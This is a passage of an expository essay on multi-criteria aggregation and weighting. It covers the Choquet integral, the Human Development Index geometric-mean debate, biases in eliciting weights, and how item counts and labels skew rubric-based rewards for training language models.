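The Choquet integral goes further and gives a weight to every set of criteria. Write $\mu(S)$ for the weight of set $S$, with $\mu=1$ for the full set, and require that adding a criterion never lowers the weight. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(n)}$, with $x_{(0)}=0$, and let $N_i$ be the set of criteria that score at least $x_{(i)}$. The total is

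$$C_\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)}-x_{(i-1)}\big)\,\mu(N_i).$$

This example uses only urgent advice and tone, and assumes that a reassuring tone has no value without the advice. Urgent advice alone has a weight of 0.6, tone alone has 0, and the two together have 1. B scores 0.8 for urgent advice and 0.4 for tone. Both scores reach 0.4, which contributes $0.4\times1$. Only urgent advice goes higher, and its remaining 0.4 contributes $0.4\times0.6$, for a total of 0.64. C, with 0.6 for urgent advice and 0.5 for tone, gets 0.56. A, with 0.1 for urgent advice and 1.0 for tone, gets only 0.10, because tone adds nothing above the urgent advice score.

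Here the pair is worth more than the sum of its members, but when two criteria overlap, the pair can be worth less. Clarity and explanation might have weights of 0.7 each and 1 together, so an answer that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other would get 0.66 instead of the average, 0.50. The Choquet integral can therefore also increase compensation. It still cannot represent a case where a reassuring tone does harm by keeping someone at home, because a higher score on a criterion never lowers the total.

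*RIGA* (2023) shows that the weighted sum and the ordered weighted average are both special cases. The weight of a set is the sum of its members' weights in a weighted sum, and depends only on the number of members in an ordered weighted average. Without these restrictions, an analyst has to choose $2^n-2$ weights, which is 30 for five criteria and more than a million for twenty. According to *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018), obtaining them all is almost impossible even for a fairly small set of criteria. Analysts often let criteria interact only in pairs, which reduces the number to 14 for five criteria and 209 for twenty. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) treats pairs as sufficient for real applications.

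### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from a sum to a geometric mean is the UNDP's 2010 change to its Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per head. Until then, the index was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current version. Life expectancy scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85, and income runs from \$100 to \$75,000 on a logarithmic scale. Benin's scores for 2023 were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean would be 0.525. UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean of adults' schooling and children's expected schooling within the education score. It accepts full compensation there because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enrol their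 children.

Rodríguez, the head of research at UNDP's report office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should emphasize health more than before, but under the arithmetic mean, the value of a health improvement does not depend on how bad health has become.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that came with the new formula. He calculated that an extra \$0.51 a year per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, compared with about \$9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average annual income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value the index placed on a year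 of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

The formula for the rate shows where the 51 cents comes from. If $Y$ is income per head and $L$ is life expectancy, the value of a year under the geometric mean is

$$\frac{Y\,\ln(Y/Y_{\min})}{L-L_{\min}}.$$

In 2010, the lower limits were \$163 for income and 20 years for life expectancy. Zimbabwe's income was \$176, which makes the numerator about \$13.50. Its life expectancy was about 47, so the result is roughly 50 cents. Income was so close to its lower limit that a tiny gain had a large proportional effect on the income index. With a lower limit of \$100, the same calculation would give \$3.70.

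The arithmetic mean would also have produced a low figure. With the other 2010 limits, it values a year of life at about 10% of average income everywhere, or \$18 in Zimbabwe. The logarithm of income already gave a year of life a low value where incomes were low, and the geometric mean then divided Zimbabwe's figure by about 35. By contrast, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the journal version of his argument, Ravallion found that the new index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

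Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they value, and does not put a social value on longevity. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could not dismiss the new ones as irrelevant. This is a strong answer, because an index that rises when lives get shorter and incomes grow by 52 cents ranks the second situation above the first, even if it is meant to measure capabilities.

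Anand wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean because he holds that an extra year of life should count the same in every country. He also disputes UNDP's statement that the geometric mean prevents changes in any dimension from going unnoticed. If the three scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first to 0.8 increases the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero.

Fleurbaey defends the geometric mean on this point. A person would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so the year adds more to a country's score when conditions are better. He thinks priority for poor countries belongs in a separate step that compares the needs of different countries. UNDP's list of scores leaves out that step. His argument supports a lower value for the extra year in Zimbabwe than in Italy, but not the figure of 51 cents, which depends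 heavily on a debatable zero point. Fleurbaey himself asks for strong reasons for such zero points, or checks that the conclusions hold under other choices.

Ravallion prefers an index by Satya Chakravarty that adds up the dimensions but gives each one diminishing returns, which limits how far one can substitute for another. In this index, the value of a gain in health doesn't depend on income or schooling. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's index has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but less sensible country rankings.

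The disputed change had little effect on averages, though it altered the price of a year of life in one country by a factor of 35. Rodríguez reports that sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

### Seventeen methods and ten invented countries

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested how much the choice of method changes a ranking. They invented ten countries with five indicators: carbon dioxide emissions, material footprint, life expectancy, education and income. Country C had the worst result on both environmental indicators, and country I had the worst on the other three. After using local scaling to convert the data to scores from 0 to 1, they ranked the countries by 17 methods and compared each ranking with the one from an equally weighted arithmetic mean. They measured agreement with a rank correlation,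 which equals 1 when two orders are identical.

Thirteen of the other 16 methods had correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Even the minimum reached 0.88, and no country moved by more than two places. The exceptions were PROMETHEE, at 0.75, and two methods that take their weights from the data, at 0.55 and 0.56. One of these two, principal component analysis, gave the environmental indicators negative weights and put country C first. Part of PROMETHEE's difference came from its unequal weights, since its correlation with a weighted sum using the same weights was 0.90. Changing only the weights of the arithmetic mean gave a correlation of 0.92, so weights mattered about as much as the aggregation rule.

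Most of the disagreement was about the two countries with lopsided scores. Country C scored 0 on both environmental indicators but 0.74 on life expectancy, 0.70 on education and 0.93 on income.

| Method | Position of country C |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8th |
| AMPI | 9th |
| Geometric mean | Last, tied with country I |
| Minimum | Last, tied with country I |
| Pairwise majority methods (Copeland and Kemeny–Young) | 6th |

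The majority methods, which are non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense, ranked country C higher than the fully compensatory mean did, because C beat many countries on the three social indicators. Most score-based methods put it ninth or tenth. The two countries at the bottom tied because of the hidden veto, since local scaling gave each of them at least one zero.

The reviewers also compared a balanced profile, with 0.4 on every indicator, with an uneven one that has 1 on the two environmental indicators and 0 on the rest. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.4. The uneven profile's score was 46% of the balanced profile's under the Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator, and 0 under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. Under AMPI it was 62% of the balanced profile's with scores converted to a scale starting at 0, and 90% on the original scale from 70 to 130. Anyone can run this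 test on a proposed rule before collecting data, as long as they state the scale.

In the invented dataset, one country fails badly on two indicators and still comes sixth, which is enough to show that a majority rule does not protect against such failures. The dataset cannot show how common they are, because the reviewers deliberately included the two extreme countries and chose how ordinary to make the other eight. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences in correlation of less than about 0.1.

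A high correlation between two rankings can also hide the most important change. If one of ten countries drops from sixth place to last and the four below it each move up one, the correlation is still 0.88. Results may differ on real data too. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* applied a pairwise majority rule to the 2020 index and found substantial changes in rank compared with the geometric mean.

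## Setting weights: what they mean and how people get them wrong

In the test on ten invented countries, changing the weights altered the ranking about as much as changing the aggregation rule did. Many weights come from asking people how important each criterion is. People answer this question readily, but their answers are not the numbers a weighted sum requires.

### Exchange rates and votes

In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight is the value of its swing, the change from the worst to the best level in the range considered. The ratio of two weights is the value of one swing relative to the other. A wider range makes the swing larger, so the weight has to rise too.

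Suppose a manager choosing a machine calls safety "70% of the decision" and cost the other 30%. The candidates have safety ratings from 96 to 98 out of 100 and cost between €1 million and €4 million. An analyst rescales both ranges to run from 0 to 1 and applies weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Two points of safety are then worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the €3 million cost range, which is €7 million. A machine rated 98 therefore beats one rated 96 even if it costs €3 million more.

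The manager may have had the full safety scale in mind, from 0 to 100. In that case 100 points are worth €7 million, and two points are worth €140,000 if every point counts equally. The correct weights for the actual ranges are then

$$\frac{0.14}{0.14+3}\approx 0.045\ \text{ for safety}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{0.14+3}\approx 0.955\ \text{ for cost}.$$

The analyst's weights overstate the value of safety relative to cost by a factor of 50. But the two points could be worth far more than €140,000. If the ratings mean that 4% of the worse machines and 2% of the better ones injure someone, the better rating halves the injuries. The analyst has to ask what that particular change is worth.

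A book by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls insufficient attention to ranges "the most common critical mistake", as Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs*. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people often make when judging how much of one objective compensates for another.

In outranking methods, by contrast, a weight is a criterion's voting power. In *On the use of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, Munda (2017) wants weights of this kind for public policy because he does not want good efficiency to offset very poor effectiveness. He treats weights as "importance coefficients", not as trade-offs, and recommends rules based on pairwise majorities.

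Weights elicited for a weighted sum are wrong for a voting rule such as ELECTRE I, and vice versa. For the machines, weights of 0.045 for safety and 0.955 for cost suit a weighted sum. In ELECTRE I they would give cost almost all the votes, so a machine that is €1 cheaper could outrank one that is two points safer, unless a veto applied. A voting weight of 0.7 for safety is reasonable if the manager means that a lead on safety should outvote a lead on cost, but using 0.7 as an exchange rate in a weighted sum leads to the €7 million.

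An analyst can find voting power by asking about groups of criteria. For the chest-pain answers, the analyst might ask whether a lead on urgent advice should outvote leads on explanation and clarity together, whatever the sizes of the leads. If so, urgent advice needs more weight than the other two combined. For a geometric mean, the analyst needs to ask a different question, such as what percentage rise in the explanation score would offset a 10% fall in the urgent-advice score.

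### Swing and trade-off questions

Swing weighting asks people to compare the swings themselves. For the chest-pain answers, with every criterion on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Imagine an answer that scores 0 on all five criteria.
2. Choose the criterion you would most like to raise to 1, and give that swing 100 points. Suppose this is urgent advice.
3. Give points to the other swings in proportion. Suppose explanation gets 50, completeness and clarity get 37.5 each, and tone gets 25.
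4. Divide by the total, 250. This gives the familiar weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10.

With local scales, which run from the worst to the best of the three answers, the person judges smaller swings. If their preferences are the same and every tenth of a point on a given criterion counts equally for them, they should give these points.

| Criterion | Range among the three answers | Points | Weight |
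|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice | 0.1 to 0.8 | 70 | 0.463 |
| Explanation | 0.4 to 0.9 | 25 | 0.165 |
| Completeness | 0.3 to 1.0 | 26.25 | 0.174 |
| Clarity | 0.5 to 0.9 | 15 | 0.099 |
| Tone | 0.4 to 1.0 | 15 | 0.099 |

Completeness now has more weight than explanation because the answers differ more on it. The answers still rank A, C, B with these weights, as they did on the fixed scales.

People can answer trade-off questions without assigning points. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) used these questions for a choice of flat, with monthly rent from €600 to €1,500, a commute of 5 to 15 kilometres and shops 100 to 500 metres away. Suppose a tenant cares most about the swing in rent. One flat costs €1,500 and has a 5-kilometre commute. Another has a 15-kilometre commute, and both are 500 metres from the shops.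 The tenant lowers the second flat's rent until the two are equally attractive, say at €1,050.

Write $w_B$ for the weight of the most important criterion, $v_B$ for its value function, and $x$ for the level at which the tenant is indifferent. The weight of the other criterion is

$$w_k = w_B\,v_B(x).$$

If value rises linearly as rent falls, €1,050 is halfway up the scale, so the commute has half the weight of rent. Suppose a similar question about the shops gives €1,320, a fifth of the way up. The three weights are then in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.2, or 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12 when scaled to sum to 1.

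These answers imply a price of €45 a month for each kilometre of commuting, which the tenant can check against experience. But the resulting weights depend on the value function. If the first €450 off the rent brought 60% of the value of the full reduction, the commute would have 0.6 times the weight of rent.

### How far people adjust for ranges

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that compared direct questions about importance with swing and trade-off questions. In one comparison that Baron describes, participants weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from \$25,000 to \$35,000, against its vacation days, which ranged from either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25. If each day is worth the same, vacation should get twice as much weight relative to salary with the second range, because it is twice as wide.

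*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's results on an index that is 0 if people do not adjust their weights and 1 if they adjust them as much as the theory requires. Direct importance weights scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78. The swing and trade-off methods therefore removed much of the error, but not all. The trade-off method also gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

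Other experiments also found that people adjust weights too little when the range changes. Monat reports that two experiments by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found negligible sensitivity. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested direct ratios and a regression on people's judgments. Weights from both methods adjusted too little, with an average index of 0.34, and direct ratios did worse. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also tested the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare the importance of criteria two at a time. AHP weights, like those from direct ratios, responded less to the range than swing and trade-off weights did.

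According to Fischer, people adjust their weights more to each criterion's range when a method makes them compare amounts of value across criteria. A question about importance does not require this comparison, and people may answer it with their own range in mind. Morton and Fasolo consider such questions meaningless and refuse to answer them, but accept that the answers may reflect something psychologically real.

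Monat also counts a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as evidence of the error, because five of its six experiments found no effect of range. Baron sees those results as encouraging. The participants rated whole options, and the researchers inferred how much of one thing they would give up for a unit of another. The amount a person would give up to shorten a commute by a kilometre should not depend on the longest commute on the list. Because that amount should stay fixed, the weight for the whole range has to change when the range changes.

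Baron's later experiments were less encouraging. He asked 53 people how much they would pay to cut an hour from a shopping trip. On average, they would pay \$15.68 when buying a \$90 CD player and \$29.44 when buying a \$270 television, although the hour saved was the same. He also cites a survey in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries. Trade-off questions can therefore give different exchange rates depending on the amounts used in them.

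Adjusting weights too little causes the largest errors when a criterion has a high importance weight but the options barely differ on it. Monat illustrates this with three cars.

| Criterion | Importance weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | \$16,100 | \$16,000 | \$15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

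With local scales from 0 to 10 and these weights, the Cavalier scores 7.0, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, an arithmetic error). The Cavalier wins because it is \$200 cheaper than the Accord. The Accord is best on everything except price, so the Cavalier beats it only if price has more than half the weight.

Full adjustment would lower the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord would win easily. Monat calculates that an index of 0.62, the figure for Fischer's swing weights, would leave the weight on price at 0.507. The Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94. The example is extreme, and Monat accepts that insufficient adjustment often makes no difference to the final choice.

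### Even steps and split criteria

The numbers people choose also depend on a method's starting number. The SMART procedure starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion, while swing weighting starts by giving 100 to the most important. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that people tend to move from the starting number in fairly even steps. In her illustration, the same person might use 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The ranking is the same, but the largest normalized weight is 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting. She concludes that people mostly express a rank order, which is then treated as a measurement of value.

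Verbal judgments have the same problem. In the AHP's standard scale, "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 to 1. Pöyhönen and her colleagues tried another scale, on which the phrase stood for 2.33 to 1. Participants used the phrase about equally often on both, in 22% of their judgments on the standard scale and 18% on the other. With two criteria, the same phrase therefore gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on the scale.

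These habits can make weights too equal. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier test by Rezaei on a task with known correct weights. SMART and swing weighting both gave too little weight to the more important criteria and too much to the less important ones. Morton and Fasolo link this to people's general tendency to divide quantities fairly evenly among whatever categories a question presents.

Dividing a criterion into parts can therefore increase its total weight, an effect known as splitting bias. In a simple model, people report weights halfway between their true weights and equal ones. With five criteria, equal weights are 0.20 each, so a criterion with a true weight of 0.40 gets 0.30. If an analyst divides that criterion into three parts, there are seven criteria, and equal weights would give the three parts 3/7 of the total, or about 0.43. People then give the parts a combined weight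 of about 0.41, although what they value has not changed.

Pöyhönen reports an experiment in which participants weighted two broad criteria, and also weighted their parts, four for one criterion and two for the other. On average, the criterion with four parts got a weight of 0.53 when weighted as a whole and 0.64 when its parts' weights were added up. Equal weights for all six parts would have given it 0.67. But one participant's weight for it rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some people. Pöyhönen therefore objects to earlier studies that inferred a bias in individuals from group averages.

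Double counting is another error, and it can occur even when people weight every criterion as they intend. Suppose half of a clarity score reflects how well an answer explains the cause of the pain, which the explanation criterion already measures. If explanation has a weight of 0.20 and clarity has a weight of 0.15, the effective weight of explanation rises by 0.075 to 0.275. Correlation alone does not prove double counting. Cheap flats may tend to be small, but a tenant can care about rent and space for separate reasons. A better test is whether an improvement on one criterion would still matter if the quality measured by the other stayed the same.

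### Fixed scales and cross-checks

Monat recommends keeping importance weights and scoring the criteria on global scales. The buyer draws on experience to name a terrible price, which scores 0, and an excellent one, which scores 10. If those prices are \$20,000 and \$12,000, the three cars score between 4.875 and 5.125 on price, so the \$200 difference has little effect.

In an experiment with 42 students and staff at an American university, everyone ranked the Accord first with global scales, and 98% did so under swing weighting with local scales. The gap was larger for second place. The Saturn was better than the Cavalier on two criteria, equal on one, and cost \$100 more. All participants ranked it above the Cavalier with global scales, but only 86% did with swing weights. In a similar experiment with televisions, the figures for second place were 100% and 77%. With guitars, the two methods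 gave almost the same results.

Monat designed these choices to expose the weakness of local scales and decided in advance which ranking was correct. Some of the 14% who preferred the Cavalier may have valued \$100 more than a little extra style and fuel economy. The experiments do show that people found importance weights easier, since 67% preferred them and 21% swing weights.

Global scales help only if people have the same range in mind when they judge importance. The participants' ideas of a terrible price for a family car ranged from \$22,000 to \$60,000. If one buyer sets the ends at \$18,000 and \$31,000 and another at \$18,000 and \$60,000, the same weight on price makes each dollar count 69% less for the second. Under the additive model, a weight on a global scale has to measure the swing between its end points, so combining global scales with swing weights accounts for the range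 only once. Monat advises against the combination, arguing that it accounts for the range twice. Swing questions can also show whether a buyer's idea of importance fits the chosen scale. Morton and Fasolo mention a claim that importance and swing weights agree closely on scales running from "neutral" to "good", but they know of no direct test.

The swing weight matrix makes the range harder to forget. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, developed it because their students said they understood swing weights and then went back to judging importance. The analyst places each criterion in a grid that has three levels of importance across the top and three levels of variation down the side. A criterion must get more weight than any other that is lower on one dimension and no higher on the other. Safety in the machine example would go in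 the cell for high importance and low variation, so every highly important criterion with more variation would have to outweigh it.

The US Army used the matrix in a 2005 study of about 100 bases, and three experienced analysts needed several hours to define its levels. The matrix does not settle how a very important criterion that varies little compares with a less important one that varies a lot, so people still have to judge the size of the swing in that case.

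Another remedy is to ask overlapping questions and have people resolve any contradictions. Baron tested this with 63 people who compared side effects of medical treatment. In the clearest case, they judged how bad a 50% chance of a mild side effect was relative to certainty of it, how bad the mild effect was relative to a severe one, and how bad the 50% chance of the mild effect was relative to the severe one. The third answer should equal the product of the first two, but across all methods it was about 6% too high on average.

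A computer program required the participants to remove the contradiction, and they chose which answers to change. Halving the chance or the duration of the mild effect should halve its weight relative to the severe one, so the right ratio was 0.5. Their answers gave a ratio of 0.526 before the correction and 0.505 afterwards. They also made larger changes when the correction moved them towards the right ratio than when it moved them away. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from forcing the answers to agree.

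Sun and colleagues applied a similar idea to trade-off questions. They expected people to start from a criterion's worst level and adjust too little. If so, using the most important criterion as the reference should produce different weights from using the least important one. The 336 participants gave the following average weights to three criteria, classified by each person's own ranking.

| Reference criterion | Most important | Middle | Least important |
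|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Least important | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The average differences are modest, but one person's weight for the middle criterion changed by 0.66. The researchers conclude that using both references reduces the bias. The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the bias itself, because the combined weights come from the same answers and would naturally fall between the other two sets. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment cannot show which set is closest to them.

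### Weights from rankings

If people can reliably give only a rank order, an analyst can ask for nothing more and calculate the weights. The SMARTER method asks people to rank the swings and uses rank-order centroid weights, which are the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. For $n$ criteria, the criterion in position $i$ gets

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With five criteria, the weights are 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. In the chest-pain example, completeness and clarity tie for third place and get 0.123 each. C scores 0.584, B 0.583 and A 0.551. The original weights rank the criteria in the same order but give A the highest score, so the order of importance alone does not determine the best answer.

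Pöyhönen points out that rank-based weights can change when an analyst splits a criterion, even if the person ranking the criteria is perfectly consistent. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for cost. The rank-based formula gives quality 0.75 and cost 0.25. If the analyst divides quality into two parts with true weights of 0.35 and 0.25, cost moves into first place and gets 0.61. The total for quality falls from 0.75 to 0.39.

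A more cautious approach is to keep every set of weights that fits what the person has said. Pöyhönen describes "preference programming", in which people give intervals, such as a ratio of two weights between 2 and 4, and narrow them until one option beats another under every set of weights still allowed. She tested it with groups discussing traffic plans and found that it helped structure their discussion.

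Robust ordinal regression starts from comparisons of whole options instead. The analyst finds all the additive models that reproduce those comparisons and uses them to compare every other pair. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under every compatible model, and *possibly* preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. The full method also lets the value functions vary, but the following example keeps the scores fixed and varies only the weights.

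Suppose a doctor compares two imaginary answers about chest pain. The first scores 0.6 on urgent advice and 0.5 on everything else, and the second scores 0.3 on urgent advice and 0.8 on everything else. If $u$ is the weight on urgent advice, the doctor's preference for the first answer means that

$$0.6u+0.5(1-u) > 0.3u+0.8(1-u),$$

so $u$ must be above 0.5. B leads A by 0.7 on urgent advice and trails by at most 0.7 on any other criterion. B therefore beats A however the doctor would divide the remaining weight. By the same reasoning, B necessarily beats C and C necessarily beats A. One comparison settles the whole ranking without anyone naming a weight.

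A weaker statement of preference might not settle whether A or B ranks higher. If the second imaginary answer scored 0.7 on the other criteria instead of 0.8, preferring the first would imply only that $u$ is above 0.4. A would then beat B if most of the remaining weight went to completeness, but B would beat A if most of it went to clarity. The analyst could ask for another comparison or report that the order is undecided.

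The conclusions also depend on the comparisons being right. Someone who overlooks a small range when setting weights may also overlook it when comparing options. If no additive model fits two of a person's comparisons, the person may have made a mistake, or the criteria may interact in a way that a sum cannot represent.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

Even a correct weight does not show how much a criterion affects the ranking. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in total scores that comes from criterion $j$ is

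$$\frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the scores on that criterion. Suppose the company keeps the weight of 0.7 for safety and uses the full safety scale, so ratings of 96 to 98 become 0.96 to 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.007 for safety and 0.3 for cost, safety accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in the totals.

Correlations also matter. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$ (with $\rho_{jj}=1$) and $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the totals, the correlation between criterion $j$ and the total is

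$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,\rho_{jk}}{\sigma_V}.$$

Suppose three criteria have equal weights and equal standard deviations. If the first two correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with the third, each of them correlates at 0.84 with the total, while the third correlates at only 0.47. If the third instead correlates at −0.6 with each of the others, its correlation with the total is −0.13. Options with higher totals then tend to be slightly worse on the third criterion, although it has the same weight as the others.

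In the extreme case of the three chest-pain answers, urgent advice has the largest weight, but its correlation with the total score is about −1.00 because the answers rank in the opposite order on all four other criteria.

An analyst who sees this may want to raise the criterion's weight until its influence matches how important it seems. For the machines, that would repeat the manager's mistake. Safety has little influence because the candidates are almost equally safe, and a larger weight would overvalue the remaining difference. If the weights are meant as exchange rates, they need changing only when a rate is wrong. In the chest-pain example, the analyst could ask whether gains of 0.5 on explanation, 0.7 on completeness, 0.4 on clarity and 0.6 on tone make up for a loss of 0.7 on urgent advice.

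## Weights and scales in rubric rewards

Rubric authors often skip that kind of question. They give each item a label such as "essential", or a number of points, without saying what change in the response the points reward. The number of items on each theme and the judge's scoring habits then alter the weights further, without anyone deciding that they should.

### What a label leaves out

Gunjal and colleagues print one of their medical rubrics in full. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is risky.

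| Item | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the working | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 3 |
| Interprets the blood result | Optional | 2 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | −1 |

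Suppose one answer recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning but meets the four items about the calculation and the data. It gets 13 points, loses one for the pitfall, and scores 12 out of 22, or 0.55. Another answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation. It gets 9 points, or 0.41, and loses to the unsafe answer. (A strict judge might withhold the three points for the working, because that item also mentions the adjusted dose. The two answers would then tie.)

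This is arithmetic on the published points, and Gunjal and colleagues did not test it. The label "essential" does not specify whether a good calculation should make up for an unsafe dose. If it should not, and the other points stay the same, the dosing item needs more than 8 points.

The label also leaves the swing undefined. An answer that recommends 300 mEq and one that recommends 780 mEq both fail the dosing item and lose the same 5 points, although the second mistake is much larger. On a pass/fail item, the swing runs from a typical failing answer to a typical passing one, so the right weight depends on which failures the policy produces. If training removes the large errors and leaves only small ones, 5 points may be too many. This is an inference from how swing weights work, not a result from a rubric experiment.

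For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with one hand-chosen number per label. The model trained with the labels scored 37.2% on 1,000 questions from the medical benchmark HealthBench, and the model trained without them scored 38.8%. The difference is too small to show that the labels did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

### Many small items against one large one

Suppose a chest-pain rubric gives 5 points for urgent advice and 1 point for each of ten items about tone and layout. An answer that omits the advice but meets all ten other items scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that includes the advice and meets four of the other items scores 0.60. In the experiments on splitting, many people gave a criterion more weight when it was divided than when it was whole. A theme in a rubric can gain weight in the same way without any bias, because its total points depend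 on how many items the author thought of.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes the 931 criteria of ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions with rubrics by AI researchers. Core findings have a weight of 3 but make up only 14% of the criteria. Another 51% have a weight of 2, and 35% have a weight of 1. Core findings therefore have about 23% of the total weight (0.42/1.79). By this calculation, an answer that missed all of them and met every other criterion would typically score about 0.77.

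Item counts also favour some kinds of requirement over others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something and only 8.6% rewards avoiding something. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a model to give each "avoid" item a weight at least equal to the points an answer could gain on other items by violating it. For example, if padding an answer with guesses could satisfy three more items worth 2 points each, avoiding false claims should be worth at least 6 points.

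Another remedy is to fix each theme's share in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, gives each category a fixed share of the score, split among the items in that category. Adding checks to a category reduces the weight of each check without changing the category's share. In the chest-pain rubric, an author could give urgent advice 70% and tone and layout 30%, so each of the ten small items would count for 3%. The author would still have to compare swings to choose those percentages.

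### Rubrics that a model writes

Language models write many training rubrics, including those in the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, and often repeat criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) combines rubrics that a model writes in several roles, and removes only criteria with identical wording. The argument for keeping similar criteria is that agreement between roles can signal importance. It may be some evidence, but a model could also mention politeness in several roles because it is easy to think of.

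*Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats repeated requirements as a problem. The method randomly leaves out rubric items during training. If it drops each item with a probability of 0.3, for example, a requirement that appears in three items disappears completely only 2.7% of the time. The paper proposes grouping similar items and dropping them together.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reduce the weight of items whose verdicts tend to agree. Suppose three items vary equally, two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third is unrelated. Their method gives the pair weights of 0.30 each and the third item 0.40. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method identified the better of two responses in 73.3% of 350 pairs, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for model-assigned weights, a lead of about three pairs over the latter.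 The method can underweight two distinct qualities that happen to occur together in good answers.

In this experiment, the rubric items affected accuracy more than their weights did. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, have a model compare the importance of items two at a time. Their prompt defines the more important item as the one whose failure should lose the response more credit, which is close to describing a swing. On the benchmark RubricBench, the resulting weights picked the preferred response 79.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% for weights that the model assigned directly and 77.1% for equal weights. The weights from pairwise comparison also beat equal weights on the other five benchmarks, while directly assigned weights did worse than equal weights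 on two of those. The researchers chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated its results.

These comparisons only give a ranking, which a fixed ratio converts into weights. With a ratio of 3, an essential item gets three times the weight of each of ten equally minor items. That is 3/13, or 23%, of the total, so the ten minor items together still outweigh it. But the prompt instructs the model to rank duplicates lower, which should help when the minor items overlap.

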